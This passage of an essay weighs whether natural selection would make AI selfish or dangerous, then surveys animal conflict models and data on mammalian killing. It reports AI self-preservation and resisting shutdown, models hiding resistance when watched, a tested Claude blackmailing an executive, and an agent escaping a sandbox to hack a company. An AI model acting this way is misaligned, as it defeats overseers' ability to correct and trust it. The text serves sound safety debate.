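That would be selection, but it would be extremely slow. Suppose people paired with one type of AI raised 2.2 children on average and people paired with another raised 2.0. If the two types started out equally common, the first would reach 52% after one generation and 72% after ten, which would take at least 250 years. AI developers replace their models many times within a human generation, so the AI a child ends up with would probably depend more on the latest release than on which type the child's parents had.

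Rainey's example of businesses is more plausible, because the process does not depend on people having children. Companies vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, its owners could copy the system elsewhere and recruit new people to work with it. The new company would resemble the old one, and the market would favour companies that reliably produced such offspring. A fast-food franchise already works a little like this, with a manual in place of the AI. Rainey expects these companies to hire, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

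But in every known transition of this kind, the parts lost autonomy. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion gave up most of its genome and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, and Rainey thinks humans could end up in a similar position, essential but subordinate. Having made the AI ourselves would not protect us. As a warning, he cites the facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, which arose from one animal's own cells and now spreads from devil to devil as an independent lineage. This is also a problem for Agüera y Arcas, who takes comfort from AI's human origins.

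Hochberg is calmer about such a change, describing it in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology announcement as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But the stability of the whole does little to make up for the loss to a part that wanted to make its own decisions. Neither biologist treats a merger of humans and AI as certain. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that Rainey's paper does not predict one, and according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), both want people to steer the process to preserve human agency.

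### Why examples are not enough

Kropotkin expected readers to object that he had shown animals in too favourable a light. He replied that this was unavoidable after so much talk of pitiless struggle, and that he was describing only one factor in evolution. He also conceded that it would be extremely difficult to estimate, even roughly, how common mutual aid is compared with fighting.

The evidence for a general tendency to cooperate consists largely of successes. We know about the bacterium that became the mitochondrion because its descendants are in our cells. Nobody has counted the bacteria that entered other cells and were digested, or that killed their hosts. If only one such meeting in a billion led to a lasting merger, that merger could still transform life on Earth, but it would be a poor guide to what usually happens when two organisms meet.

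Selection also produces cooperation, but cooperation lasts only under certain conditions. Gould faults Kropotkin for sometimes writing as if mutual aid evolved for the good of the species. In Darwin's theory, mutual aid has to benefit the individuals that practise it or, as Hamilton later showed, their relatives. A deer that crosses the Amur in a herd is presumably safer than one that crosses alone, so herding can spread without any deer making a sacrifice. Selection works against helping when the harm to the helper outweighs the benefit to the helper and its kin.

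Kropotkin's examples of cooperation included ants, which bring up swallowed food for hungry nestmates. But he added that they treat an ant that refuses as an enemy, and that different species fight terrible wars. He also praised burying beetles for burying a dead mouse or bird together without quarrelling over who would lay eggs in it. Biologists have since watched these beetles fight over small carcasses until one pair is left in possession.

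The same objection applies to the other side, since a lion that kills cubs is no better evidence of a general law than an ant that shares food. To weaken premise 1, critics of the argument about AI therefore only need to show that selection often rewards cooperation, not that evolution favours it overall.

AI systems could cooperate closely with one another and still treat people as ants treat a rival nest, so reassurance about AI requires the conditions for cooperation to hold between AI and people. Rainey accepts this even for the partnerships he describes. He expects that independently evolving AI would develop interests of its own, and that people would need ways to police it, punish it or choose a different partner. People can do this at present because they own the computers and can stop running a model that serves them badly. An AI system that could get computing power without their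 consent would have much less reason to cooperate with them.

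## The case that AI is bred, not naturally selected

The biology of lions and deer matters much less if AI never went through anything like their evolution. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), four years before Hendrycks wrote. They reasoned that animals have a survival instinct because they had to evolve, and that the impulse to dominate others comes from that instinct. AI never had to evolve, so they concluded that it has neither. In their view, people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, but intelligence doesn't produce that drive any more than horns do.

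The standard reply is that self-preservation could arise without evolution, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless their makers explicitly built them otherwise. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, wrote, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Resources also help with almost any goal, as does protection against anyone who wants to change the system's goals. A system whose only goal was to fetch coffee might therefore still have a reason to gather power and resist interference. This argument is called instrumental convergence.

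In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry answers that the argument that an AI with a goal will resist shutdown relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". A chess program has the goal of checkmate in a loose sense, and it can't checkmate anyone once it is unplugged, but no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to win. Its goal extends no further than the game. An animal's goals persist from one situation to the next because they all derive from survival and reproduction. Boudry thinks developers should give AI only conditional goals, which apply while the system is running and remain subject to further instructions. They might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the system's reward to zero.

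Boudry's chess example is weaker than he suggests, because a chess program searches only board positions and can't consider being unplugged, whereas Omohundro and Russell are concerned with systems that plan in the world. Penalizing a system for resisting shutdown by taking away its reward also has a flaw. Suppose a system earns 10 for finishing a task and nothing if someone switches it off halfway. It then has no reward to lose by resisting. If resistance has even a 10% chance of succeeding unnoticed, it is worth 1 on average, against 0 for submitting. But Boudry is right that the argument covers only systems with lasting goals of their own, and developers may not need to build those.

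### More and less Darwinian

Zador and LeCun's claim that AI never evolved is too simple if Lewontin's three conditions are all that evolution takes. Boudry and Friederich, whose article appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, accept that AI can meet the conditions. They leave instrumental convergence aside and argue that evolution comes in degrees. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had proposed in 2009 that we picture evolving populations in a space with several dimensions, among them:

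- Fidelity: how accurately offspring copy their parents. Natural selection works best when copying is very good but not perfect.
- Reproductive specialisation: whether a few cells, such as eggs and sperm, do all the reproducing.
- Smoothness: whether small changes in an organism make small changes in its fitness.
- Dependence on intrinsic features: how far success comes from an individual's own traits rather than from luck.

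Most animals are close to the Darwinian extreme on all of these. Slime moulds are not, because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest. Most computer viruses aren't either, because they copy themselves but have no source of mutations.

Boudry and Friederich think AI develops very differently from how animals evolve. New variants in animals come from copying errors and sex, but it isn't clear what would produce them in AI. If designers introduce changes on purpose, the changes can be large, because engineers partly understand what they are building. Aircraft, for example, improved through an understanding of aerodynamics as well as trial and error. AI developers also constantly borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent until, Boudry and Friederich argue, natural selection "loses traction".

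The point about borrowing is doubtful. Bacteria often pass genes directly to one another, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Müller and colleagues list the same kind of borrowing among the factors that would make AI evolve faster.

Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct it by designing the variants or by choosing among them, and choosing has more effect. Mutations are as random in kennel dogs as in wild wolves, but a breeder decides which dogs reproduce.

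### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich's main charge against Hendrycks is that he shifts between two senses of "natural selection". When he argues that AI is under natural selection, he uses Lewontin's definition, which includes breeding. When he argues that natural selection makes organisms selfish, his evidence comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. Hendrycks defends himself in an appendix by saying that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions are met, but it matters a great deal for predicting traits. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, just as wolves do, but many breeds became meek because people often killed threatening dogs or prevented them from mating.

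Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich classify AI as domesticated by this test, because people decide which systems to train, release and withdraw, even when developers use evolutionary methods to improve them. GPT-5, for example, exists because developers built it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced. Boudry and Friederich expect people to weed out any systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

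Darwin described unconscious selection as a case between natural selection and deliberate breeding. People keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed, but it changes anyway. A firm that keeps whichever AI agent earns the most, without checking how, selects in much the same way. The firm fully controls reproduction but may still end up with agents that have a trait nobody wanted, which is what Hendrycks fears.

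Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Breeders fully control the reproduction of the American Bully XL, yet the dog sometimes attacks its owners, and an army could have the same control over AI and select it for lethality. Like Hendrycks, they would expect AI that went feral, copying itself without supervision and competing for money and processor time, to evolve over many generations into systems that seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined an army setting up such a competition deliberately, in a walled-off jungle where millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them.

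A domesticated AI might also fake docility if it understood what people were selecting for. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system would do this, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is fair, but selection could still spread a trait it did not create. Suppose that, by chance, training leaves 20 of 100 candidate models openly resisting correction and another 5 resisting only when nobody is watching. If the developer discards the 20 it catches, 80 models remain, and the only resisters among them are the 5 that hide it.

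### When competition makes products safer

Hendrycks can still argue that competition overrides what people would prefer. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting accidents, although some early critics expected competition to erode reactor safety. Competition favors whatever buyers, courts and regulators reward, as it did in the simulated markets that Pilgrim and colleagues set up.

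Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from both industries. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list in advance what might go wrong. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. They reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing what a gene was. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but their selection wasn't blind just because they didn't understand the mechanism.

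Another difference between airlines and AI supports Hendrycks's argument. An airline's customers are on board when the plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to demand safety. But the owner of an AI agent that cheats other people may profit from it. Buyers then have a reason to prefer agents that cheat, and only regulators and courts are left to oppose this.

### What training selects

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, also compares AI to domestic animals, but his main argument is about what selection acts on. In the wild, selection acts on whole organisms. Every ancestor of every living thing survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation comes before everything else.

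In machine learning, selection acts on parts and methods. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on a task. Researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently, and the datasets and training procedures that produce useful systems. None of this rewards a particular system for continuing to exist. A company can delete a model and still use what it learned from that model to build the next one, whereas a wolf that dies before breeding passes on no genes. It may also be unclear what counts as an individual, since one product can run dozens of models for a single job and then shut them down.

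Selection on parts can still produce drives in the whole. Natural selection spreads genes, which are parts, yet it produced animals that fear death. But genes spread only through bodies that live long enough to reproduce, whereas training keeps parameters because they do well on a task. This difference shrinks when the task rewards staying in operation. If an agent trains on week-long jobs and gets no reward when someone interrupts it, training will favour any behaviour that makes interruption less likely.

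Drexler's argument is more cautious than his title suggests. In a note, he accepts that AI could become self-preserving through reinforcement learning (training by reward), architectures that maintain goals over time, or economic pressure on AI and the companies that run it. Language models also learn from text by people who wanted to live and often wanted power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. He thinks all of these arise from particular conditions, which developers can change.

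He himself worries most about AI that people select because it pleases them. Social media algorithms maximise engagement, as their makers intended, and the results include addiction and polarisation. A more capable system that gave people what they appeared to want could do far more damage to their judgment, even if it had no interest in its own survival.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised several objections to Boudry and Friederich in their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI. Boudry answered these objections in his essay about the sorcerer's apprentice and sent a shorter version to the journal, which published it with a brief reply from the three.

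Boudry answers the objection that AI has too many breeders by arguing that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds through their choices, often without thinking about it. He thinks breeders are less likely to converge on one selfish type because they want different things. He attributes the harm to human intentions when a platform selects AI for engagement or a criminal selects it for attacks, as with the tobacco companies that designed addictive cigarettes.

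The authors do not return to this point in their July reply, although Boudry's answer leaves out the possibility that people with different aims share a preference. If hobbyists, advertisers and criminals all favour agents that keep running without supervision, that trait will spread in every lineage, whatever else each group wants.

Müller and colleagues also object that selecting for intelligence, unlike selecting for milk, weakens control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, and predicts that AI will become harder to control. Boudry points to chess programs and answers that a desire for dominance must come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection. In their reply, Müller and colleagues repeat that more useful AI is harder to control, but offer no new evidence.

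They are partly discussing whether an AI could escape, while Boudry is discussing whether it would want to. Selection for intelligence plainly makes an AI more able to escape. But Boudry's list of where the wish to escape could come from leaves out imitation of the people who wrote the training text.

The two sides disagree most sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues say that models are already skilled at deceiving, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks the models are only continuing a story. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude played an e-mail agent at a fictional company, discovered that the executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Boudry complains that every detail of the prompt pointed towards blackmail. He also argues that deception lowers a model's fitness, because companies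 retrain models that deceive.

Müller and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether deception evolved or came from training. Either way, it gives AI leverage over people, which could help it acquire further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. Boudry rejects this too in *What Does AI Want?*. A moth doesn't know its markings are deceptive, but its genes spread when the markings work. By contrast, he says, a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

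That can't be true of a model whose developer keeps training it on records of its use. Drexler describes fleets of deployed systems that share updates based on what they have all encountered. If one of these systems misleads its users and they reward it, the next version may be more misleading. Boudry also writes that language models will "just sit there impassively" if nobody asks them anything. A reader of the essay replied by citing an agent running on OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent did not need a survival instinct to do that, but it was not passive. Boudry himself thinks that role-played deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to e-mail and bank accounts.

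The authors' reply puts more weight on the problem of judging AI by its outward behaviour, since tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders judged animals this way until modern genetics and still produced tame dogs. But a vicious dog can hurt only a few people before someone puts it down, whereas a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy. Boudry and Friederich also accept that a sufficiently aware AI might work out what it is being tested for, which a dog cannot do.

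Müller and colleagues think these doubts are enough to justify action now. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration and conclude that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution carries risks of its own. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, though he disputes how close such agents are to evolving in the wild.

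### Where the three positions part

Those who expect selection to make AI dangerous, those who think evolution favours cooperation and those who regard AI as bred disagree on seven questions:

1. When does natural selection reward fighting? Hendrycks's premises lead to aggression only if selfish competitors often gain by it, and Kropotkin thought that animals of the same species usually do better by avoiding competition.
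2. How often do mammals kill their own kind? Both sides have vivid examples, but a general tendency needs a count.
3. When do unrelated organisms help each other? Hendrycks expects advanced AI to have little use for people, while Miller and Drexler thought secure property rights would make trade pay.
4. How did competing units become one organism, and what did the parts give up? Agüera y Arcas finds the precedents encouraging, but Rainey sees a risk that people would end up subordinate.
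5. Do machines that build their successors evolve as organisms do? Boudry and Friederich expect a very intelligent AI to plan its own improvement, so that selection would no longer be blind. Müller and colleagues think that design would make evolution faster.
6. What does human selection do to animals and AI systems? Boudry and Friederich expect it to favour docility, and Hendrycks expects competition to favour deception.
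7. What happens when nobody selects the programs? Müller and colleagues fear that people would lose control for good. Boudry also expects selfish programs to evolve, but thinks defenders would keep up with them, as they have with computer viruses.

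## When natural selection rewards fighting

Most of the time, animals with dangerous weapons don't use them on their rivals. They would if premise 2, that selfish competitors tend to become aggressive, were a general rule. In many snake species the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together, but a buck will not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx has such long, backward-pointing horns that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

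Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used these examples to pose a puzzle in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. Biologists usually explained the restraint by its benefit to the species, which would suffer if its males kept injuring one another. But a male that fought without restraint and won would leave more offspring than one that held back, even if the species suffered. Maynard Smith and Price therefore looked for a reason restraint would benefit the individual.

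### Hawks and doves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out the simplest form of their answer, the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals want the same resource, which would raise the winner's fitness by V. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. An injury lowers fitness by C. Two hawks are evenly matched, so each has a 50% chance of gaining V and a 50% chance of losing C. Two doves share the resource.

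| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk gets | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove gets | 0 | V/2 |

A population of doves doesn't last, because a hawk takes the whole resource from every dove it meets, while doves get only half on average when they meet each other. A population of hawks doesn't last either if an injury reduces fitness by more than the resource adds. Hawks then lose fitness on average when they fight each other, so a dove that retreats and gets nothing does better.

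To find where the mixture settles, let p be the share of hawks. From a random meeting, a hawk can expect p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a dove can expect (1 − p)V/2. Selection stops changing the mixture when the two are equal, which happens at

p = V/C.

If V is 20 and C is 100, 20% of the animals are hawks and the average payoff is 8. An all-dove population would average 10. If injuries become less serious and C falls to 25, the share of hawks rises to 80% and the average payoff drops to 2. Each injury does a quarter of the damage, but two hawks now meet in 64% of contests instead of 4%, so the total damage is four times as great.

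Fighting can therefore spread when it becomes less harmful, even though this leaves every animal worse off, including the hawks. No animal gains by giving up fighting, because at this point a dove does no better than a hawk. The loss is greatest when C equals V, where every animal is a hawk and the average payoff is zero. If C falls further, the animals fight just as often but do each other less harm, and the average payoff recovers to 5 when C is 10.

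This is a reason to take premise 2 seriously for software. If a program has many copies, losing one does its lineage little harm, so C is low, which favours attack. But a program can play hawk only if it can seize something from its rivals, and Miller and Drexler wanted encapsulation to prevent that.

### Hitting back

The animals had more options in Maynard Smith and Price's own computer simulation. Two contestants took turns, and on each turn a contestant could make a safe move (such as wrestling), make a dangerous one (such as biting) or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Contestants gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for being seriously injured, with smaller adjustments for scratches and for time saved.

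They programmed five strategies. Hawk always made dangerous moves. Mouse never made them, and fled from any opponent that did. Bully attacked, but backed down if its opponent kept fighting. Retaliator fought safely unless its opponent attacked, and then attacked in return. Prober-Retaliator did much the same, but occasionally attacked unprovoked to see whether its opponent would retaliate.

Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. Hawks averaged 80 points against Mice, but lost about 18 against Retaliators and 19.5 against each other. Retaliators averaged 29 among themselves. In a population of Retaliators, no other strategy could score higher, though Mice could score the same. Maynard Smith and Price called such a strategy evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that once most of a population adopts it, no mutant strategy brings higher fitness. They expected populations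 to end up consisting mostly of Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, which seldom do each other serious harm. This outcome depends on the ability to hit back, since Hawks would spread through a population of Mice.

Two changes to the numbers would make Hawk the best strategy. The first is to raise the chance that a single dangerous move causes serious injury from 10% to 90%, so that whoever strikes first usually wins before the other can respond. A reliable first strike puts nearly all the risk on the victim. This differs from the Hawk-Dove game, where two hawks run equal risks and more severe injuries therefore make hawks rarer.

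The second change is to make retreating unhurt as bad for an animal's reproductive success as a serious injury. This would fit a species whose members fight once in their lives and reproduce only if they win. In a long-lived species with many chances to mate, an injury does more harm because it puts all the later chances at risk, so selection favours caution even more strongly.

Rivals that can't injure each other may still lose a lot by competing. Maynard Smith and Price also modelled contests in which whoever holds out longer wins a prize of value V, and both sides lose more the longer the contest lasts. No fixed limit is stable, because a mutant that held out slightly longer would win every time. In the stable population, the loss x that an animal will accept before giving up varies from contest to contest, with probability density (1/V)e^(−x/V). Each contestant then loses V/2 on average.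 Each also wins half the time, so its average gain is V/2 as well, and the losses cancel out the whole value of the prize.

### Why many contests end early

Animals can avoid much of this harm if they can tell who would win. Funnel-web spiders fight over webs, and early in a fight they shake the web, which reveals any difference in weight. The lighter spider then retreats. Maynard Smith (1989) reports in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that a small lead weight glued to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner. Safe forms of fighting, such as pushing, can also show who would win, because an animal that is good at pushing is probably also good at goring.

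However, a short fight doesn't prove that the animals assessed each other. In *Exaggerated male hindlegs function as pure weapons*, Boisseau and Emlen (2025) distinguish mutual assessment, in which each animal compares itself with its rival, from self-assessment, in which each animal monitors only its own condition and stops when it reaches its limit. In both cases the weaker animal tends to leave first. According to Moore (2008), animals may also not assess their opponents if the prize is valuable enough.

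Ownership can also settle a contest. Animals that follow a rule biologists call Bourgeois fight when they hold a territory and retreat when they don't. Two such animals never fight each other, because one of them is always the intruder. With V at 20 and C at 25, the owner gets 20 and the intruder gets nothing, so an animal that is equally often in each position averages 10, compared with 2 in the mixture of hawks and doves. A hawk among them would also get 20 as owner, but as an intruder it would fight and lose 2.5 on average, which brings its average down to 8.75. A hawk does worse than the animals that respect ownership whenever C is greater than V.

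This explains how something like property could evolve without anyone to enforce it. But Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that the rule can break down when the stakes are highest. An intruder that respects ownership will probably never reproduce if it needs a territory to breed, owners keep theirs for a long time, and vacancies are rare. It then loses almost nothing by dying in a fight, so C is close to zero and the rule is no longer stable. Grafen called this the desperado effect. He expected respect for ownership to settle minor disputes, such as those between speckled wood butterflies over short-lived patches of sunlight, but not disputes over territories an animal could hold for years.

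Respect for ownership helps create desperados, because secure owners leave fewer openings for other animals. Frequent fatal fights have the opposite effect, since they leave territories vacant and make waiting more worthwhile. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) modelled these feedbacks in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*. When every animal in the model fought at the start, evolution most often led to complete or partial respect for owners. They all kept fighting if animals without territories died young, owners lived long, new territories were hard to find and fights were seldom fatal. A population without any aggression was never stable.

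Kokko and colleagues also reviewed the field evidence and found it inconclusive. In animals from sea urchins to mammals, owners usually win, but often they are also stronger or have more to lose. Many experiments can't separate these explanations from respect for ownership itself.

### When it pays to fight to the death

An animal that risks its life for a prize also risks everything it could have gained later. The biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar turned this into a condition in 1990. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, state it as follows. Fatal fighting can evolve when

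Vo/V < 1 − r,

where V is the value of the present contest, Vo is the value of the animal's future outside it, and r is the relatedness between the rivals. Suppose the prize is worth ten offspring. Strangers, for whom r is zero, can be expected to fight to the death if the rest of their lives would bring them fewer than ten. For full siblings, with r at 1/2, the future has to be worth fewer than five. If there is no future outside the contest, the condition holds for every pair of rivals that are not genetically identical.

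Some nematode worms come close to this last case. They live in the soil without feeding or breeding until they enter an insect larva, the only place where a male can mate. A male that kills all his rivals inside the larva may have hundreds of thousands of descendants, according to Science News' *Fighting like an animal doesn’t always mean a duel to the death*.

Fig wasps allow a better test because species differ so much in how their males fight. The wasps develop inside figs, and in many species the wingless males mate with the females before the females leave. Some species have armoured males with huge jaws that can cut off a rival's head, while the males of others don't fight at all. Males might fight less where their rivals are likely to be their brothers, as Hamilton suggested, or where a fig contains many females, because each female is then a smaller share of the matings a male can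 expect in his lifetime.

Researchers compared 25 wasp species from seven kinds of Malaysian fig. They put nearly ripe figs in jars, waited for the wasps to emerge, and scored every male's injuries on a scale from 0 to 8. A lost antenna counted as half a point and a lost head as 8. They estimated relatedness from the sex ratio, because mothers produce a smaller proportion of sons when few of them share a fig. Because closely related species tend to fight in similar ways, the researchers reduced the 25 species to 16 independent comparisons.

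Males were injured less in species with more females per fig, while relatedness did not predict injury. In the most violent species, almost half of the males had the worst kind of injury. The average number of females per fig ranged from two to nearly 600 across species and accounted for 28% of the variation in injury, or 38% without the comparisons among pollinating wasps, which did not fight in any of the species studied. The result fits Enquist and Leimar's reasoning, but it rests on only 16 comparisons, and the link was weaker when only severe injuries were counted.

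### Rivals who compete only with relatives

Relatedness made no difference, which is surprising because selection can favour helping a relative when rb is greater than c. West, Pen and Griffin, in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, explain why this doesn't reduce fighting among male fig wasps. The males compete only with other males in the same fig, and sparing one of them doesn't increase the number of females. A spared brother therefore gains at the expense of the other males, who are on average just as closely related to the male that spared him.

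For example, suppose four brothers share a fig with 20 females and each mates with five. If a brother's mates count half as much as a male's own, each male's total is 5 + 15/2, or 12.5. If one male kills a brother without getting hurt, the three survivors mate with about 6.7 females each. The killer's total rises to about 13.3, because he and his other brothers get the dead male's mates.

One way to build this into Hamilton's rule is to replace the benefit b with

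b = B − a(B − c),

where B is the benefit before anyone has to compete for it, c is the cost to the helper, and a measures how local the competition is, from 0 (spread across the whole population) to 1 (entirely among neighbours). Take siblings with B = 3 and c = 1. If a is 0, rb is 1.5 and helping pays. If a is 0.5, rb is exactly 1 and the helper breaks even. If a is 1, b shrinks to the cost, rb is only 0.5, and no relatedness below 1 is enough.

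This complicates Hendrycks's worry that identical copies of an AI model would help one another. Relatedness (r) between identical copies is 1, so if they competed only with each other, the gain from helping would exactly equal the loss, and selection would neither favour nor oppose helping. The copies would have more reason to cooperate against outsiders, because one copy's gain would not have to come from another copy.

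In at least three violent species of fig wasp, however, males rarely have the chance to fight a brother, so their violence does not prove that animals readily kill their brothers. Cook, Reuter and colleagues, in *Fighting in fig wasps*, ran genetic tests on the males and found that few figs contained brothers, apparently because a mother typically laid only one son in each. All the fights they observed were between unrelated males, and about a fifth were between males of different species, which presumably were not competing for the same females.

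Relatedness can still matter if a fight might destroy what the rivals are competing for. When a colony of the Mediterranean ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* loses its queen, it usually rears more than one replacement, but only one survives. The new queens are full sisters, and because of the way ants inherit their genes, their relatedness (r) is 0.75. A later-born queen has almost no other chance to reproduce, so she would be expected to risk death in a fight. Yet in experiments she usually gave way and died, even after researchers had removed one of the first-born queen's mandibles.

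Cronin and Monnin suggest that she has something to lose after all, because both queens might die. If she gives way, her sister inherits the colony, which is worth 0.75V to her. If she fights an equal opponent and one of them survives, she can expect the average of V and 0.75V, or 0.875V. Fighting is therefore better only if the risk that both die is less than one in seven. If the risk is greater, selection favours the queen that lets herself be killed. Such cases are probably rare, because they require very close relatives and a fight that endangers the winner.

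### Killing neighbours in a dish

Bacteria can't assess a rival or plan an attack, but many kill with toxins. Some strains of *E. coli* make colicin, a toxin that kills sensitive strains. The producers grow more slowly than sensitive bacteria, and a cell has to burst to release the toxin. In 1981 Chao and Levin tested when this strategy succeeds by putting the two kinds together in liquid and in soft agar, a jelly that holds bacteria in place.

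In liquid, the producers had an advantage only if they made up more than about 2% of the population at the start. In soft agar, they had an advantage even when they started as one cell in a million.

The difference lies in who gets the food that the dead bacteria would have eaten. In liquid the cells are mixed at random, so the surviving sensitive bacteria gain as much from each death as the producers do. When producers are rare, they still grow more slowly but kill too few rivals to make up for it. Suppose making the toxin lowers a strain's growth by 1% an hour, and each percentage point of producers in the flask kills 0.5% of the sensitive cells an hour. If producers made up 2% of the population, they would kill 1% of the sensitive cells an hour, just enough to offset their slower growth. Below 2%, their share would shrink.

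In agar, each cell grows into a colony of its own descendants. When some of them release toxin, they clear competitors from the area around the colony, and the food there goes mainly to their surviving relatives. The toxin is concentrated around the colony, so it matters little how rare the strain is elsewhere in the dish.

The cell that bursts gains nothing itself. Bursting is altruistic towards the cell's clone but aggressive towards other cells, so this aggression did not evolve through selfish behaviour by individual cells. That supports Ramsey and Tao's view that evolved AI could be dangerous without being selfish.

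Spatial structure can also protect sensitive cells from attackers. If each strain grows in a large block of its own, most sensitive cells are safe because the toxin reaches only those along the border. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* describes this effect in earlier experiments. The killers do best when they are close enough to reach their victims but also close enough to their own kind to keep the benefits of killing. Bisesi, Chacón and colleagues (2025), in *Selection for toxin production in spatially structured environments increases with growth rate*, found that selection for toxins in such environments is stronger when bacteria grow faster.

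### Conditions that favour fighting

Whoever starts a fight between groups may not suffer the harm it causes. *Leaders of war* discusses a model in which high-ranking members have first claim on whatever their group wins, so V is larger for them than for the others. They can therefore gain from a war even when the rest of the group loses more than it gains. The same could be true of people who send machines to fight for them.

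Premise 2 is therefore true of some populations and false of others. Selection is more likely to reward fighting when:

- the prize is worth more than an injury costs, or nearly as much;
- a loser would have few other chances to reproduce;
- the first strike usually disables the victim before it can hit back;
- rivals cannot tell in advance who would win;
- no convention such as ownership settles disputes, or the convention leaves some animals with nothing;
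- the attacker or its kin can keep what the victim loses;
- relatives compete mainly with one another, so that sparing one gains nothing overall;
- those who decide to fight take more of the prize, or less of the risk, than those who do the fighting.

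## How often mammals kill their own kind

The models of fighting don't establish how often real animals meet the conditions that reward it. Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) made the broadest attempt to find out in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*. They collected records of how mammals of 1,024 species had died and calculated the percentage of each species' deaths caused by its own members. They counted infanticide, cannibalism, attacks between groups and all other killing within a species. The records covered about four million deaths, according to National Geographic.

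Almost 40% of the species had at least one recorded killing. Killings made up 0.30% of deaths on average across all species, or about one in 330, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.19 percentage points). Some species are far above the average. The rate is highest in meerkats, where other meerkats cause more than 19% of deaths, according to Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016).

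Closely related species tended to have similar rates. Killing was uncommon among bats, whales, and rabbits and hares, but common among primates. Biologists measure this resemblance with a number called lambda, which is 0 if ancestry predicts nothing and 1 if species differ as much as they would if the trait had drifted at random along the family tree. For killing, lambda was above 0.6 but clearly below 1, so rates can change a good deal between close relatives. Social species killed more than solitary ones, and territorial species more than non-territorial ones. The higher rate in social species fits poorly with Kropotkin's picture of sociable animals, but it doesn't refute it, because animals that live together have more occasions both to help and to kill.

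Gómez and colleagues then estimated a rate for humans based only on our place in the family tree. It came to about 2% of deaths, more than six times the mammalian average. Accounting for humans being social and territorial made little difference (2.1% with it, 1.9% without), so most of the excess comes from being primates. The rate they found for prehistoric bands and tribes was also close to 2%. It later rose far above that in many periods and fell below it in state societies.

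The records behind these figures have large gaps. If a species' true rate is 0.3%, a sample of 100 deaths has a 74% chance of containing no killings, so a species can look peaceful just because few of its deaths have been recorded. Gómez and colleagues think the 40% figure is probably too low. The human data can err in either direction, because many fatal wounds leave no mark on a skeleton and excavated battlefields can make a period look more violent than it was.

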